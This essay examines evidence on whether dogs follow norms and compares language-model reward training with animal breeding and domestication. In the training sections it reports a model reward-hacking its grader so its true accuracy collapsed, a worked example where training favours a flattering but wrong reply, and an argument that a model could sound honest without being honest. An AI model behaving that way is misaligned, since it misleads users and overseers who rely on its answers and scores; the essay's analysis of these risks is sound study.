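Hertel and colleagues conclude that dogs attach a ban to the immediate situation, and link it to the person who issued it only after repetition. The results fit this conclusion, but the experiment was a hard test of whether dogs can generalise a rule. "This is mine" is one person's claim, and a human guest might also think it had lapsed once that person left and someone else stood there silently. The dogs could also eat whatever they chose in these trials, so breaking the ban had no bad consequences.

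Even with the new person, the dogs took the nearer dish less often than when they had a free choice. The ban may still have had some effect, or a stranger standing over the food may have put the dogs off regardless of the ban. Nobody had stood behind the dish in the free-choice trials.

Dogs do carry longer training over to new people. *Using Principles from Applied Behaviour Analysis to Address an Undesired Behaviour* describes four dogs whose owners had trained them not to jump up. Over two weeks, the dogs also rarely jumped up at someone who had not trained them. This person knew the training method and may have behaved much as the owners did, so the result doesn't show how the dogs would treat an ordinary visitor. It also doesn't show whether the dogs were following a rule or acting out of habit.

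Guide dogs come closest to recognising a good reason for an exception. Trainers teach them to refuse a command to walk forward when a car is coming. This looks like putting the purpose of the command above the command itself, but the dogs rehearse these refusals in training, so they may only be responding to the car as a stronger cue than the owner's voice.

### The guilty look

Many owners say their dog looks guilty after doing something wrong, even before they have found out. If so, the dog may be judging its own behaviour by a rule. In 2009, Alexandra Horowitz tested this with 14 dogs. Each owner forbade the dog to eat a treat and left the room, and then either the dog ate the treat or the experimenter took it away. When the owner returned, they either scolded the dog or greeted it warmly. The dogs looked guiltier when they were scolded, whether or not they had eaten the treat. Dogs that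 were scolded but hadn't eaten it looked guiltiest.

Scolding might have hidden a weaker effect of the misdeed itself, so Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015) left it out in *Are owners' reports of their dogs’ ‘guilty look’ influenced by the dogs’ action …*. They tested 96 dogs. Half ate the forbidden food, and the experimenter removed it before the other half could eat it. In half of each group, the experimenter put food back before the owner returned, so that none appeared to be missing. The owner watched the dog for ten seconds without speaking and then guessed whether it had eaten the food. Owners accused 26 of the 48 dogs that had eaten it and 26 of the 48 that had not. Putting the food back made no overall difference either.

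The experimenter stayed with the dog throughout and tapped the floor near the food if the dog hesitated, which some dogs may have taken as permission. Ostojić and colleagues also note that the owner's departure may have weakened the ban, as it did in Hertel and colleagues' study. They recommend repeating the test with automatic equipment. The owners' guesses are also an indirect measure, although owners should be good at noticing anything unusual about their own dogs.

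*Owners' Beliefs regarding the Emotional Capabilities of Their Dogs and Cats* reports that owners recognise guilt by head posture, body posture and eye contact. A dog that holds its head low, shrinks its body and looks away is typically frightened or submissive. An animal inclined to avoid conflict with people could behave this way without knowing it had broken a rule, so the guilty look is not evidence that dogs judge their own conduct. This doesn't prove that dogs have no rules, since people can also follow a rule without feeling guilty when they break it.

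### Searching in the wrong place

Dogs can also be so responsive to people that they make mistakes. In a test that psychologists devised for infants, an experimenter repeatedly hides an object at place A and lets the infant find it, then hides it at place B while the infant watches. Ten-month-olds often keep searching at A. They do this more often if the experimenter makes eye contact and talks to them while hiding the object, perhaps because they take the hiding as a lesson about where the object belongs.

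In *Differential sensitivity to human communication in dogs, wolves and human infants*, Topál, Erdőhegyi and colleagues (2009) found a similar pattern in dogs. The dogs searched in the wrong place in 75% of trials when the experimenter communicated with them, 39% when the experimenter hid the object without communicating, and 17% when there were no social cues. Wolves raised by people did not show this pattern.

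If the dogs had learned a general rule about where to look, who hid the object should not matter. The researchers therefore brought in a new experimenter for the trials at B. The infants kept searching at A, but the dogs were now more likely to search at B. Topál thinks infants learn something they can apply elsewhere, while dogs relate the signals to a particular person and situation, according to National Geographic's *Dogs and babies prone to same classic mistake*. Hertel and colleagues object that changing the experimenter also interrupts the test, and their own results suggest that an interruption alone can change what dogs do.

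Critics also questioned whether the dogs had learned anything from the communication. *Comment on "Differential sensitivity to human communication in dogs, wolves, and human infants"* (2010) argues that the search task was unusual and the version without social cues was a poor control. During the B trials, for example, the experimenter had made movements towards A that might have distracted the dogs. In *Does the A-not-B error in adult pet dogs indicate sensitivity …*, Kis, Topál and colleagues (2012) removed these movements and kept the dogs from forming a habit of running to A by not letting them fetch the object during the A trials. The dogs still made the mistake of searching at A, but less often when the experimenter drew their attention to B in the same way as to A.

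More recent results suggest that dogs can make the same mistake for different reasons. In *Do ostensive verbal signals have a unique importance when communicating with dogs?*, Dobos, Lugosi and Pongrácz (2025) tested 75 dogs. Some were from cooperative breeds, which work under close human direction, such as herding dogs, and others were from breeds that work more independently, such as terriers. The experimenter either called the dog's name and spoke to it in an encouraging tone or recited a poem in a flat voice. On the first B trial, only the dogs from cooperative breeds that heard the poem did better than chance.

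The dogs from independent breeds that heard the poem paid the least attention to the experimenter, so they may just have gone back to where they had last found the reward. *Social Interaction with an “Unidentified Moving Object” Elicits A-Not-B Error in Domestic Dogs* reports that dogs also make the error after interacting with a moving object, so the signals need not come from a person. Communication clearly affects where dogs search, but there is much weaker evidence that they learn a rule from it.

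### Copying actions that achieve nothing

Dogs sometimes copy an action that does nothing to get them food. *Watched or not* (Mackie, Trehorel and Huber, 2024) used a task from *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?* (Huber, Popovová and colleagues, 2018). The dog's caregiver gets down on hands and knees, touches a blue dot and then a yellow dot on the wall with their nose, and goes to a wooden panel more than a metre away. There the caregiver pushes a small door to the left, also with their nose, and shows the dog the food behind it. Touching the dots has no effect on the door. The dog then has a minute to do as it likes.

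Of 63 dogs, 24 touched a dot in at least one of their four trials. Whether the caregiver watched or faced the wall made no difference to this. But dogs copied the useful action, the way the caregiver opened the door, more accurately when the caregiver was watching. In 29 trials, a dog both touched a dot and got the food, and in 22 of these it touched the dot only after eating, when it had no practical reason to do so.

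Mackie and colleagues conclude that dogs copy useless actions because they are close to their caregiver, not to please someone who is watching. Learned obedience explains this result less well than the results with forbidden food. But only seven dogs touched a dot in more than one trial, and the study had no comparison group that hadn't seen a demonstration, so some of the touching may have been curiosity. The caregiver was also still in the room when facing the wall.

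Mackie and Huber (2024), in *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, tested 81 dogs on a different task, with a ball as the reward. Dogs that had already had a chance to learn which action mattered still copied the useless one, so confusion about how the task works doesn't fully explain the copying. The evidence that dogs copy because they are close to their caregiver is mixed. Huber, Kubala and Cimarelli (2022), in *Overimitation in Dogs*, found no significant overall link between copying and the quality of each dog's relationship with its caregiver.

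Haugeland requires conformists both to imitate others and to censure those who behave differently. Nobody corrected the dogs that ignored the dots, and the dogs had no opportunity to correct anyone else. The experiments show that some dogs tend to do as their people do, and a norm could develop from that tendency. They don't show that the dogs thought touching the dots was the proper way to get food.

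### Fairness and ownership

Some norms concern who should get what. In 2009, Friederike Range and colleagues asked dogs to give a paw while another dog sat beside them. Dogs that got no food stopped cooperating sooner when their neighbour was fed than when they were alone. They did not seem to mind if both dogs got food but the neighbour's was better. This could be a limited sense of fairness, and one suggestion was that domestication had made dogs tolerant of smaller inequalities.

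Jennifer Essler and colleagues tested that suggestion in 2017 with wolves and dogs that lived in packs at the Wolf Science Center. The animals had to press a buzzer with a paw. Both species stopped sooner when only their partner got food or when their partner got better food. Domestication therefore neither created this response nor removed dogs' sensitivity to reward quality. Pet dogs may be more tolerant because of their experience with people.

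A norm of fairness would apply to every member of the group, including the one that gets more. Neither experiment showed an animal objecting when it got the better reward. An animal that stops working when another gets more may only be frustrated about its own share.

The evidence on ownership has a similar gap. In 2018, Tibble and Carvalho distinguished possession from property. An animal respects possession if it leaves an object alone while another animal controls it, and respects property if it does so even when the owner is not holding or guarding the object. Many animals respect possession. Some monkeys, for example, avoid taking objects from lower-ranking monkeys, and wolves usually let a pack member keep small prey it has caught. There is no clear evidence yet that any non-human animal respects property.

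Dogs are a promising species for studying respect for ownership, because people constantly teach them which toys, beds and food they may use. The results from Hertel and colleagues look more like respect for possession, since the dogs took the experimenter's dish more readily after she had left it, even briefly. But she returned or someone else took her place before the dogs could choose, so the experiment did not test whether they would leave an unguarded dish alone. Homes with several dogs would allow a better test. If a dog left another dog's toy alone while that dog was away, researchers would still have to rule out fear of a dominant housemate, a person's past scolding or a lack of interest in the toy.

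### Could dogs have norms without human concepts?

Some philosophers think such experiments set the standard too high. Evan Westra, Simon Fitzpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2024 that researchers look for "normative regularities", patterns of conformity that a community maintains socially. An animal could take part in one without having the concept of a rule, feeling guilt or explaining its behaviour. Kristin Andrews, who works with them, argues that an animal may have a sense of "how we do things" without being able to reflect on it.

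Play fighting is a plausible example of a norm among dogs. Dogs bow to signal that they want to play, and they adjust how roughly they play to their partner's size and age. If dogs that bite too hard lose their playmates and learn to hold back, the other dogs are maintaining a pattern of behaviour. Play is a better place to look for norms among dogs than an obedience test, where people make and enforce all the rules.

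The proposal is a sensible way to find norms in a community without requiring language, but it doesn't show why an individual conforms. A dog may bite gently because it treats gentle play as the way to behave, or because hard bites have ended play before. The sense Andrews describes would be enough for following a norm, since a dog doesn't have to put the standard into words to follow it. Researchers would still need evidence that dogs have this sense.

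The simpler explanation is that dogs learn which cues predict trouble or reward. A person facing the food predicts trouble, and an angry voice predicts more of it. This explains why dogs take forbidden food when the owner leaves, why they obey a ban less when the person who issued it goes out, and why they look guilty when someone scolds them. It explains less well why some dogs copy useless actions when nobody is watching. So far, learned cues explain dogs' obedience to bans better than norm-following does, though the tests would have missed a modest respect for rules.

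The simpler explanation, that dogs respond to the person in front of them, can also be stretched to fit evidence against it. If a dog stayed off the sofa in an empty house, a sceptic could still suggest that it was responding to its owner's smell on the sofa. Researchers therefore need cases in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

In one such experiment, some owners could forbid their dogs a certain food for several weeks. In a second group of homes, an automatic device would make an unpleasant noise whenever the dog approached that food, and in a third group the dogs could eat it freely. Later, a machine would offer the food to each dog while it was alone, with the noise switched off and a hidden camera running. If the dogs whose owners had forbidden the food showed no more restraint than the dogs that had always been free to eat it, that would be strong evidence against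 norm-following. If they did hold back, researchers could test them with new foods that the owner's rule covered but that looked and smelled different. Dogs that had learned only to avoid the noise should have no reason to avoid these new foods.

The reactions of other dogs would be even more informative. Suppose a dog watches for several weeks as its owner allows a second dog on the sofa and forbids a third. Later, with no people in the room, one of those two dogs gets on the sofa. If the watching dog only wants the place for itself, it should object to either dog about equally. If it has learned whom the rule applies to and treats the rule as a standard, it should object mainly to the dog that isn't allowed there.

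## How far does training a language model resemble breeding an animal?

A dog's behaviour around forbidden food depends on both its ancestors' breeding and its own upbringing. It isn't obvious whether post-training is more like breeding or upbringing. Developers sample many replies from a model and make the ones that score well more likely, which looks like a breeder choosing parents. But they correct the same model repeatedly, which looks more like raising a puppy.

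The table compares breeding with reward training, the part of post-training in which a reward model, a human rater or an automatic check scores the model's replies.

| | Breeding animals | Reward training |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Animals with different genes and upbringings | Replies from one model to the same request |
| What selects | People choosing parents, or life around people | A reward model, a rater or an automatic check |
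| What carries over | Genes, reshuffled in every litter | All the weights, slightly adjusted |
| How fast | A generation a year in the Siberian foxes | Minutes to hours for a small model, longer for a large one |
| What the selector can see | Looks and behaviour, sometimes a pedigree | The reply, and sometimes whether it worked |

### The breeder's equation

A short formula, the breeder's equation, predicts how far one round of selection will move a population:

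R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents are above the population average. R, the response, is how far their offspring are above it. The symbol h² stands for heritability itself, not its square.

Suppose the heritability of following a pointing finger is 0.43, in line with Emily Bray's estimate of more than 40% in service-dog puppies. If dogs average 60% on a test of this skill and a breeder picks parents that average 70%, their puppies would average 64.3%, because they would inherit 43% of the parents' 10-point advantage.

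The puppies score lower than their parents because some parents scored well partly thanks to a good home or a lucky day, which puppies don't inherit. The equation also leaves out genetic effects that depend on particular combinations of genes, because reproduction breaks up those combinations.

Small changes in each generation add up quickly. Belyaev's team bred from about the top 10% of foxes. If a trait follows a bell curve, parents chosen that way average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and with a heritability of 0.43 their offspring would average about 0.75 above it. Ten such generations would put the average animal 7.5 standard deviations above the founders' average, which is probably beyond any of the founders. In real populations the change slows before that point, because selection uses up the genetic differences it depends on.

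### The same arithmetic for replies

When developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version of the model, the quantity they try to make as large as possible is:

average reward − β × drift

Drift measures how much more probable the new model makes its replies than the old one did. For one reply it is the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old, and the training program averages this over the new model's replies. The number β sets how heavily drift counts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, gives the standard result that this objective tilts the old model towards high-scoring replies. The best possible new model has these probabilities:

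new probability = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ total

Here exp(x) means about 2.718 raised to the power x, and the total is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another brings no gain, so reward − β × log(new ÷ old) must be the same for every reply. Solving for the new probability gives the formula.

Suppose a user has made a mistake, the model has three possible replies, and β is 1:

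| Reply | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Old probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and correct | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Warm and correct | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Agreeing but wrong | 0.2 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The reply that was least likely is now the most likely. This can happen even when raters disagree. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual model of raters' choices, in which a one-point gap in reward means that raters prefer the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time. Here more than a quarter of raters would choose the warm, correct reply over the agreeing one, and training would still make the agreeing one almost twice as likely.

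The same calculation applies to a group of 100 animals, of which 50 are shy, 30 calm and 20 bold. If each shy animal leaves one surviving pup on average, each calm one 2.72 and each bold one 7.39, and every pup takes after its parent, the next generation will be 18% shy, 29% calm and 53% bold. For both replies and animals, each type's new share is its old share times a measure of success, divided by the sum of those products across all types. The formula for reward training therefore has the same form as one round of selection, with exp(reward ÷ β) in place of the number of offspring.

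Training differs from dog breeding in that the whole gain from selection carries over to the next round. In the example, the average reward rises from 0.7 to 1.35, and the full gain of 0.65 is kept. In the breeder's equation, this means the response to selection (R) equals the selection differential (S), as if heritability were 1. Dogs lose some of the gain because a good home can improve a dog's behavior without changing its genes, and because reproduction shuffles the genes it does pass on. Training directly raises the probability of the reply that earned the score.

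A smaller β makes selection stronger. With β at 0.5, the agreeing reply would end at 0.80 and the blunt one at 0.04. Two rounds at β = 1, with the second starting from the result of the first, give exactly the same values, so in theory repeated gentle selection is equivalent to a single round of strong selection.

### Luck and bad judges

Biologists use a standard equation to model a population of competing types, in which a type spreads if it does better than the current average. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common method of reward training behaves in much the same way. For each request, the program samples a group of replies, compares each reply's score with the group's average, and makes the above-average replies more likely.

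Chance affects both breeding and training. In a small population, a type can spread or vanish by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. Rad and colleagues compare this to the limited number of replies the program samples. Ackermann and colleagues, for example, sampled eight replies per request. A reply with a probability of 0.2 will be missing from about one in six of those groups, and when it is missing, the program can't reward it directly, however good it is.

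Rad and colleagues mainly studied unreliable judges. They take the chance that the judge passes a good answer and subtract the chance that it passes a bad one. Their equations predict that if the difference is positive, errors only slow the training down, with a difference of 0.5 requiring roughly twice as many steps, and that if it is negative, training makes the model steadily worse. They tested this by training a model with 3 billion weights to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting the scores it received. Accuracy on new problems rose when the judge was better than chance and fell when it was worse.

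Low heritability similarly slows a breeder's progress without reversing it. But a breeder who mistakes fear for calm and breeds from the animals that freeze will get more fearful animals, and further selection by the same criterion won't correct the mistake. The example of the three replies has the same flaw.

The analysis also implies a limit, since a probability of zero multiplied by any reward is still zero. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can sharpen abilities a model already has but can't reliably extend them. This follows from the equations but is less clearly true of real models, which give almost no text a probability of exactly zero. Training on problems a model sometimes solves may also change weights it uses for problems it has never solved. Breeders face a looser version of the limit, because they can't select for a trait until some animal shows at least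 some sign of it.

### Why real networks depart from the formula

The formula assumes that the trainer can set the probability of each reply separately. In a real network, the same weights produce the probabilities of all replies to all requests. If raters reward a model for agreeing with users about films, the resulting change to the weights may also make it agree with them about medicine, although nobody scored a medical reply. Selection has side effects in animals too, partly because one gene often affects several traits.

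Training also never quite reaches the optimum. It uses a tiny sample of possible replies and stops after a limited number of steps, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the usual algorithms only approximate the solution.

An experiment by Ackermann and colleagues shows how much the route can matter. They trained a small model to write summaries in two ways. One run kept β at 0.06 throughout. The other kept β at 0.3, but every 200 steps the current model became the new starting point for measuring drift. By the formula, five rounds at 0.3 should give the same result as a single run at 0.06, since 0.3 ÷ 5 = 0.06. The reward model's scores were about the same for both. But a second, larger reward model, which stood in for what people really wanted, rated the summaries from the repeated rounds significantly higher.

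Ackermann and colleagues point out that some developers now leave out the drift penalty when an automatic check can mark the answers. The formula then gives little guidance, because without a penalty the optimum is to produce only top-scoring replies. In practice, the result depends on where the model started, which replies came up in training and when the developers stopped. The formula is therefore best read as describing the pressure on a model, as the breeder's equation describes the pressure on a herd, and neither predicts the final result.

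### Natural selection or selective breeding?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection and draw a much more pessimistic lesson than dog breeding might suggest. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they argue that selection for one thing tends to produce creatures that want something else. Hoarding nuts helps squirrels survive and pass on their genes, but a squirrel hoards nuts simply because it wants to, and it may not even know that hoarding means food in winter. A squirrel that cared only about its genes and stored nuts as part of a plan to pass them on is possible in principle, but natural selection didn't produce one.

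Yudkowsky and Soares also use people as an example. Our ancestors evolved a taste for sugar long before anyone made ice cream, and now we like ice cream. They expect the same of AI, and think a sufficiently capable system will end up preferring something strange, whatever developers reward. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that this step, on which the book's case depends, is barely justified.

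One reply is that training a model is more like selective breeding than natural selection. Developers choose the text a model learns from, the requests it practises on and the behaviour that earns a reward, whereas nobody plans natural selection or chooses its tests. On this view, dogs should be judged by whether they are good to live with, since people kept the ones that were, and not by whether they care about spreading their genes. By that standard dogs are partly reassuring, because most of them live with people without hurting anyone, and many modern breeds almost never attack a person unprovoked.

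Human Progress argues that animals often fight their rivals because they come from a long competition to survive and reproduce. Gorillas and humans share this ancestry, but an AI system doesn't, and being intelligent doesn't by itself give it any particular goal.

People who favour the breeding analogy also have doubts about it. It isn't clear that a dog's affection would still be good for people if the dog were far more intelligent than they are. Breeding is also much cruder than training, and no analogy can replace experiments on the models.

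Another problem with using dogs as the reassuring case is that the first dogs probably arose through natural selection in human surroundings, without anyone setting out to make them. The people who later bred herding dogs and lapdogs did have an aim, and so did Belyaev when he bred his foxes. Reward training also has an aim, so his foxes are a better parallel to it than the first dogs are.

But even a deliberate breeder can select only on what Darwin, quoted in Human Progress, called "external and visible characters". A tiger's coat shows what such selection can lead to. Deer can't easily tell orange from green, so a bright orange tiger is well hidden from them but conspicuous to a person. Hunting favoured coats that deer overlook, and any colour that met this condition would do.

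Likewise, a reward model scores a reply without access to the reason the model gave it. Ackermann and colleagues describe a small model trained on school mathematics, with another language model grading its answers. Although the grader had the correct answers, the small model found ways to get high marks while its true score collapsed. Developers can learn more about a model than Darwin's breeders could about an animal, by testing it in thousands of artificial situations or examining its internal activity, but only what they build into the score affects the training.

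The breeding analogy therefore answers part of the argument from natural selection. People do aim at something when they train a model, and the history of dogs suggests that deliberate selection can achieve a lot. But the analogy doesn't remove the squirrel problem. A fox that runs to the cage door may like people or may like what people bring, and both kinds of fox get the top score. Likewise, several different motives could produce the behaviour that passes a model's tests.

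### Directed changes and ready-made concepts

Breeders have to wait for mutation and the reshuffling of genes to produce variation, which arises regardless of what they want and is mostly useless to them. Training uses a method called gradient descent. The program calculates for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the score, then adjusts all the weights at once, each in the direction that improves the score.

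Training a language model works partly like breeding an animal. Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under a few assumptions, natural selection on average moves each trait in the direction that most improves fitness, as gradient descent does. The main difference is efficiency, because a program calculates the direction while a population has to find it by trial and error. Reward training still involves some trial and error, since the model has to produce a good reply by chance before the program can strengthen it. Developers can also write example replies that show the model exactly what they want, but a breeder can't specify a pup's genes that way.

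In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that gradient descent can pass on much more information than natural selection. Selection adds only a handful of bits to a genome per generation, and everything our ancestors inherited had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA. They think this bottleneck is one reason why people can be honest. Early humans needed to look like good friends, and the genome had no room for complete instructions on how to fake friendship, so the simplest solution was for people to really be friendly. A network with billions of weights has room for vast numbers of separate conversational habits, so it could learn to sound honest in every situation its trainers check without being honest.

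This argument makes the comparison with animals less comforting, since it suggests that real friendliness may have been a side effect of having too few genes. The argument depends on which solution is easier for a network to reach, and comparing the size of a genome with the size of a network can't settle that. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that gradient descent is somewhat biased toward simple solutions, and critics of their book give that bias much more weight. Training may find a general habit of honesty if that is simpler than thousands of special cases, but it may instead find "say what the rater will believe" if that is simpler still.

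The amount of information also depends on the stage of training. A choice between two replies carries at most one bit. Ackermann and colleagues trained the reward model for their summarising task on 278,496 such choices, made by another model in place of human raters. Together these carry at most 35 kilobytes of information about summary quality, far less than a genome holds. Pretraining supplies nearly everything else, from trillions of words. So the bottleneck is narrow in this kind of post-training too, and the method works with so few ratings because they build on what the model learned in pretraining.

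A language model's existing knowledge includes human concepts. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that a model has to understand words such as "honesty" and "helpfulness" very early, since so much human writing depends on them. By contrast, no animal had a concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have turned into a goal, and no wolf had a concept of a good companion for people. A model's behaviour is more likely to become organised around a concept such as honesty if the model already has that concept when developers start rewarding honest replies.

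A model can have a concept without being guided by it, just as a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, to use Yudkowsky and Soares's example. Even so, a system that has the concept of honesty is probably easier to train to be honest than one that lacks it.

Pretraining on human text has no real counterpart in wolves, though the nearest is the social ability that, according to the canine cooperation hypothesis, they had before domestication. In both cases, much of what later selection worked with already existed. But wolves acquired their social ability from living with other wolves, whereas a language model learns in pretraining to continue text containing human quarrels, apologies, laws and gossip. It has therefore absorbed a great deal about human norms before anyone rewards it for following them.

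### Breeding or raising a pup?

If gradient descent is a kind of evolution, as Buckman argues, then post-training is breeding. What a model learns within a single conversation would then correspond to what an animal learns during its life, and neither is normally passed on to later generations.

Pope disagrees in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, arguing that evolution had to work with a long series of learners that each began almost from nothing and soon died, taking most of what they had learned with them. Developers put most of their computing power into one long training run rather than millions of short ones, and the model keeps what it learns from one step to the next. On this view, training a model is more like educating one individual than like the history of a species.

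The way reward works is one reason to compare training a language model to breeding. A pup that sits for a biscuit eats the biscuit, whereas a fox in Novosibirsk never learned its tameness score, which only determined whether it would have pups. A language model's reward is usually more like the fox's score, because it determines how the model's weights change and isn't part of the text the model reads. It can therefore be misleading to say that a model works for reward the way a hungry dog works for food.

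In one respect, reward training is more like raising an animal than breeding one, because it changes the same network thousands of times instead of replacing it with a better one. Later corrections build on earlier ones, much as a pup that has learned to wait can then learn to wait at a kerb. Developers can also explain what they want in words and train the model on written principles, which resembles bringing up a child more than anything breeders do.

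On balance, post-training is closer to raising a pup than to breeding, with one large exception. Raising a wolf pup among people produces one tame wolf, but developers can run any number of copies of a trained model, all with the same weights and therefore the same habits. For the people who use them, the copies are much more like a domesticated breed than a group of individually tamed animals, although no breed is nearly as uniform. A fault that developers miss also reaches every copy, whereas a badly raised pup is a problem mainly for one household.

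A new model starts with what its predecessor learned if developers build it on the predecessor's weights. If they begin again with random weights and new pretraining, it doesn't inherit the old model's trained behaviour, just as a tame wolf's pups don't inherit its tameness. The developers then have to train the new model to fit human norms from the beginning, though they can reuse the examples, ratings and written principles that worked before.

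## What else changes when pleasing behaviour is selected?

A breeder who selects for tameness may also get unwanted traits, and so may a developer who trains a model to please. The unwanted trait may be linked to the wanted one, so that selecting for one also selects for the other, or the breeder or developer may be rewarding the wrong thing without noticing.

Suppose a kennel wants affectionate dogs and breeds from those that greet visitors most eagerly. The puppies might have weak hips because a gene for eagerness sits next to a gene for weak hips and the two are inherited together. The kennel can deal with this by checking hips as well as greetings. The puppies might also be greedy because the eager greeters were after the visitors' biscuits. In that case the kennel was selecting for greed all along, and scoring greetings more carefully will make the greed worse as long as visitors keep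 bringing biscuits.

### How one trait brings another along

A formula related to the breeder's equation predicts the size of a correlated response over one generation:

correlated response = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂

The selection intensity, i, is how far the chosen parents exceed the average in the selected trait, in standard deviations. The terms h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities. The genetic correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the genetic differences that raise one trait also raise the other. The last term, σ₂, is the second trait's standard deviation.

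Suppose a breeder keeps the tamest 10% of foxes, a selection intensity of about 1.75. Tameness has a heritability of 0.25 and the area of white fur a heritability of 0.64, so their square roots are 0.5 and 0.8. The genetic correlation between the traits is 0.3, and the area of white fur has a standard deviation of 10 square centimetres. The next generation will then have 1.75 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.1 square centimetres more white fur on average, even though the breeder selected only for tameness. Selecting equally strictly for white fur would add 11.2 square centimetres. If the genetic correlation were zero, the average area of white fur would not change, and if it were negative, the area would shrink.

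A genetic correlation can arise because one gene affects both traits, or because two separate genes lie close together and animals usually inherit them together. The formula is the same in both cases, but the second kind of correlation weakens over the generations as reproduction separates the genes. Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, describe an example from chickens. In the second generation of a cross, several domestication traits seemed to come from the same places in the genome, but after more generations of breeding, the places turned out to be distinct.

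### Floppy ears and white patches

Charles Darwin noticed that domesticated mammals share several features that their wild ancestors lack. Biologists now call this set the domestication syndrome. It includes tameness, white patches, floppy ears, curly tails, shorter muzzles, smaller teeth and smaller brains. The features are not equally widespread. *The "Domestication Syndrome" in Mammals* (Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch, 2014) lists patches of white or brown in 18 species, floppy ears in eight, and curly tails only in dogs, foxes and pigs.

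Gentler living conditions and better food, which Darwin suspected had caused the changes, can't be the whole explanation, because domestic animals that have gone wild still have small brains after as many as 40 generations. Wilkins and colleagues propose that the changes have a single source in the embryo, the neural crest cells. These cells form along the back of the early embryo and then spread through the body, where they become pigment cells, much of the skull, the beginnings of teeth and the inner part of the adrenal glands. The adrenal glands help to produce the fear and stress responses.

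On this account, people who bred from the tamest animals were selecting for smaller or less active adrenal glands. Adrenal glands can develop this way when fewer neural crest cells reach them. The same shortage would also cause smaller jaws, softer ears, and white fur on the paws and the tip of the tail, which the cells have to travel far to reach. Wilkins and colleagues expect that dozens of genes are responsible, each with a small effect on these cells, rather than one "domestication gene".

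Much of the support for this idea came from the Siberian foxes, because the team selected them only for tameness yet saw white spots, floppy ears and curly tails. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) traced the founding foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where breeders had deliberately selected for white markings and other unusual coats. In 1928 Leo Frank supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia. The Canadian foxes already had white patches, occasional floppy ears and friendliness towards people before Belyaev began his experiment. A photograph from 1922 shows Frank holding one of his foxes in his arms.

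Lord and colleagues then set three conditions for counting a trait as part of the syndrome. It must appear or spread when selection for tameness begins, it must be more common in the selected population, and tamer individuals must be more likely to have it. They found no published evidence that met all three conditions in any species, including foxes. White patches occurred in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. Ears that stayed floppy beyond three weeks were rare in both groups, at 0.23% and 0.17%. No one had reported whether the tamest foxes were the most likely to have any of these traits.

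The gap of 12% to 1% is weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because the experiment began with only 130 foxes, and a trait can become common by chance in a small breeding population. The team also knew which traits Darwin had listed, so they may have unintentionally scored foxes with white patches as slightly tamer. If so, the patches spread because the experimenters rewarded them, and the experiment is an example of the kennel's second problem. Some of the other traits may simply be signs of tameness. Foxes raise their tails when excited, and a fox under less stress can breed over a longer season.

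*Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* similarly found that the skulls of selected and unselected farm foxes differed more from those of wild foxes than from each other. The samples were small, but the result suggests that much of the change in head shape came before 1959. Brain size is no better evidence. According to Neuroscience News' *Breeding Foxes for Opposite Behaviors Produces Similar Brain Changes*, Erin Hecht and colleagues examined the brains of 30 male foxes and found no reduction in volume in the tame ones.

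### What the defenders say

Zeder (2020) replied in *Straw Foxes* that finding the syndrome in the founding foxes doesn't show that the syndrome doesn't exist. This is fair, because foxes bred for decades may already have been partly domesticated, and the traits may have come with that. But accepting it means giving up the claim that made the experiment famous, that selection for tameness alone had produced the traits from scratch. The Canadian foxes aren't evidence for that claim either, because their breeders had chosen white markings on purpose.

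*Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (Wright and colleagues, 2020) argues that the three conditions are too strict and exclude changes that nearly all domestic animals share. It proposes keeping a shorter list of tameness, body size, brain size and colour. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered that many of the brain comparisons use the wrong wild animal. Researchers had compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which descend from early domestic horses, and alpacas with guanacos, although alpacas descend from vicuñas. Dogs of average size have brains about as large, relative to their skulls, as modern wolves do.

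Defenders also cite a repeat of the fox experiment with wild-caught rats. *The domestication of the larynx* reports that selecting the rats for tameness alone also changed their behaviour, physiology and brain chemistry. Using wild-caught rats avoids the problem of the fur farms, although these rats came from a population that already lived close to people. The experiment supports the claim that selecting for tameness has side effects more strongly than the claim that those side effects include floppy ears.

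Domesticated species could share a syndrome without one mechanism explaining it. Johnsson and colleagues accept that a small core of shared changes exists but reject the neural crest explanation. Even the core changes vary a good deal between species. Domestic pigeons have brains only 7% smaller than their wild relatives', while domestic turkeys' brains are 35% smaller. Studies of several domestic species have found signs of selection near genes that neural crest cells use, but those genes have many other functions in the body, and nobody has shown that the selected versions changed tameness and appearance together.

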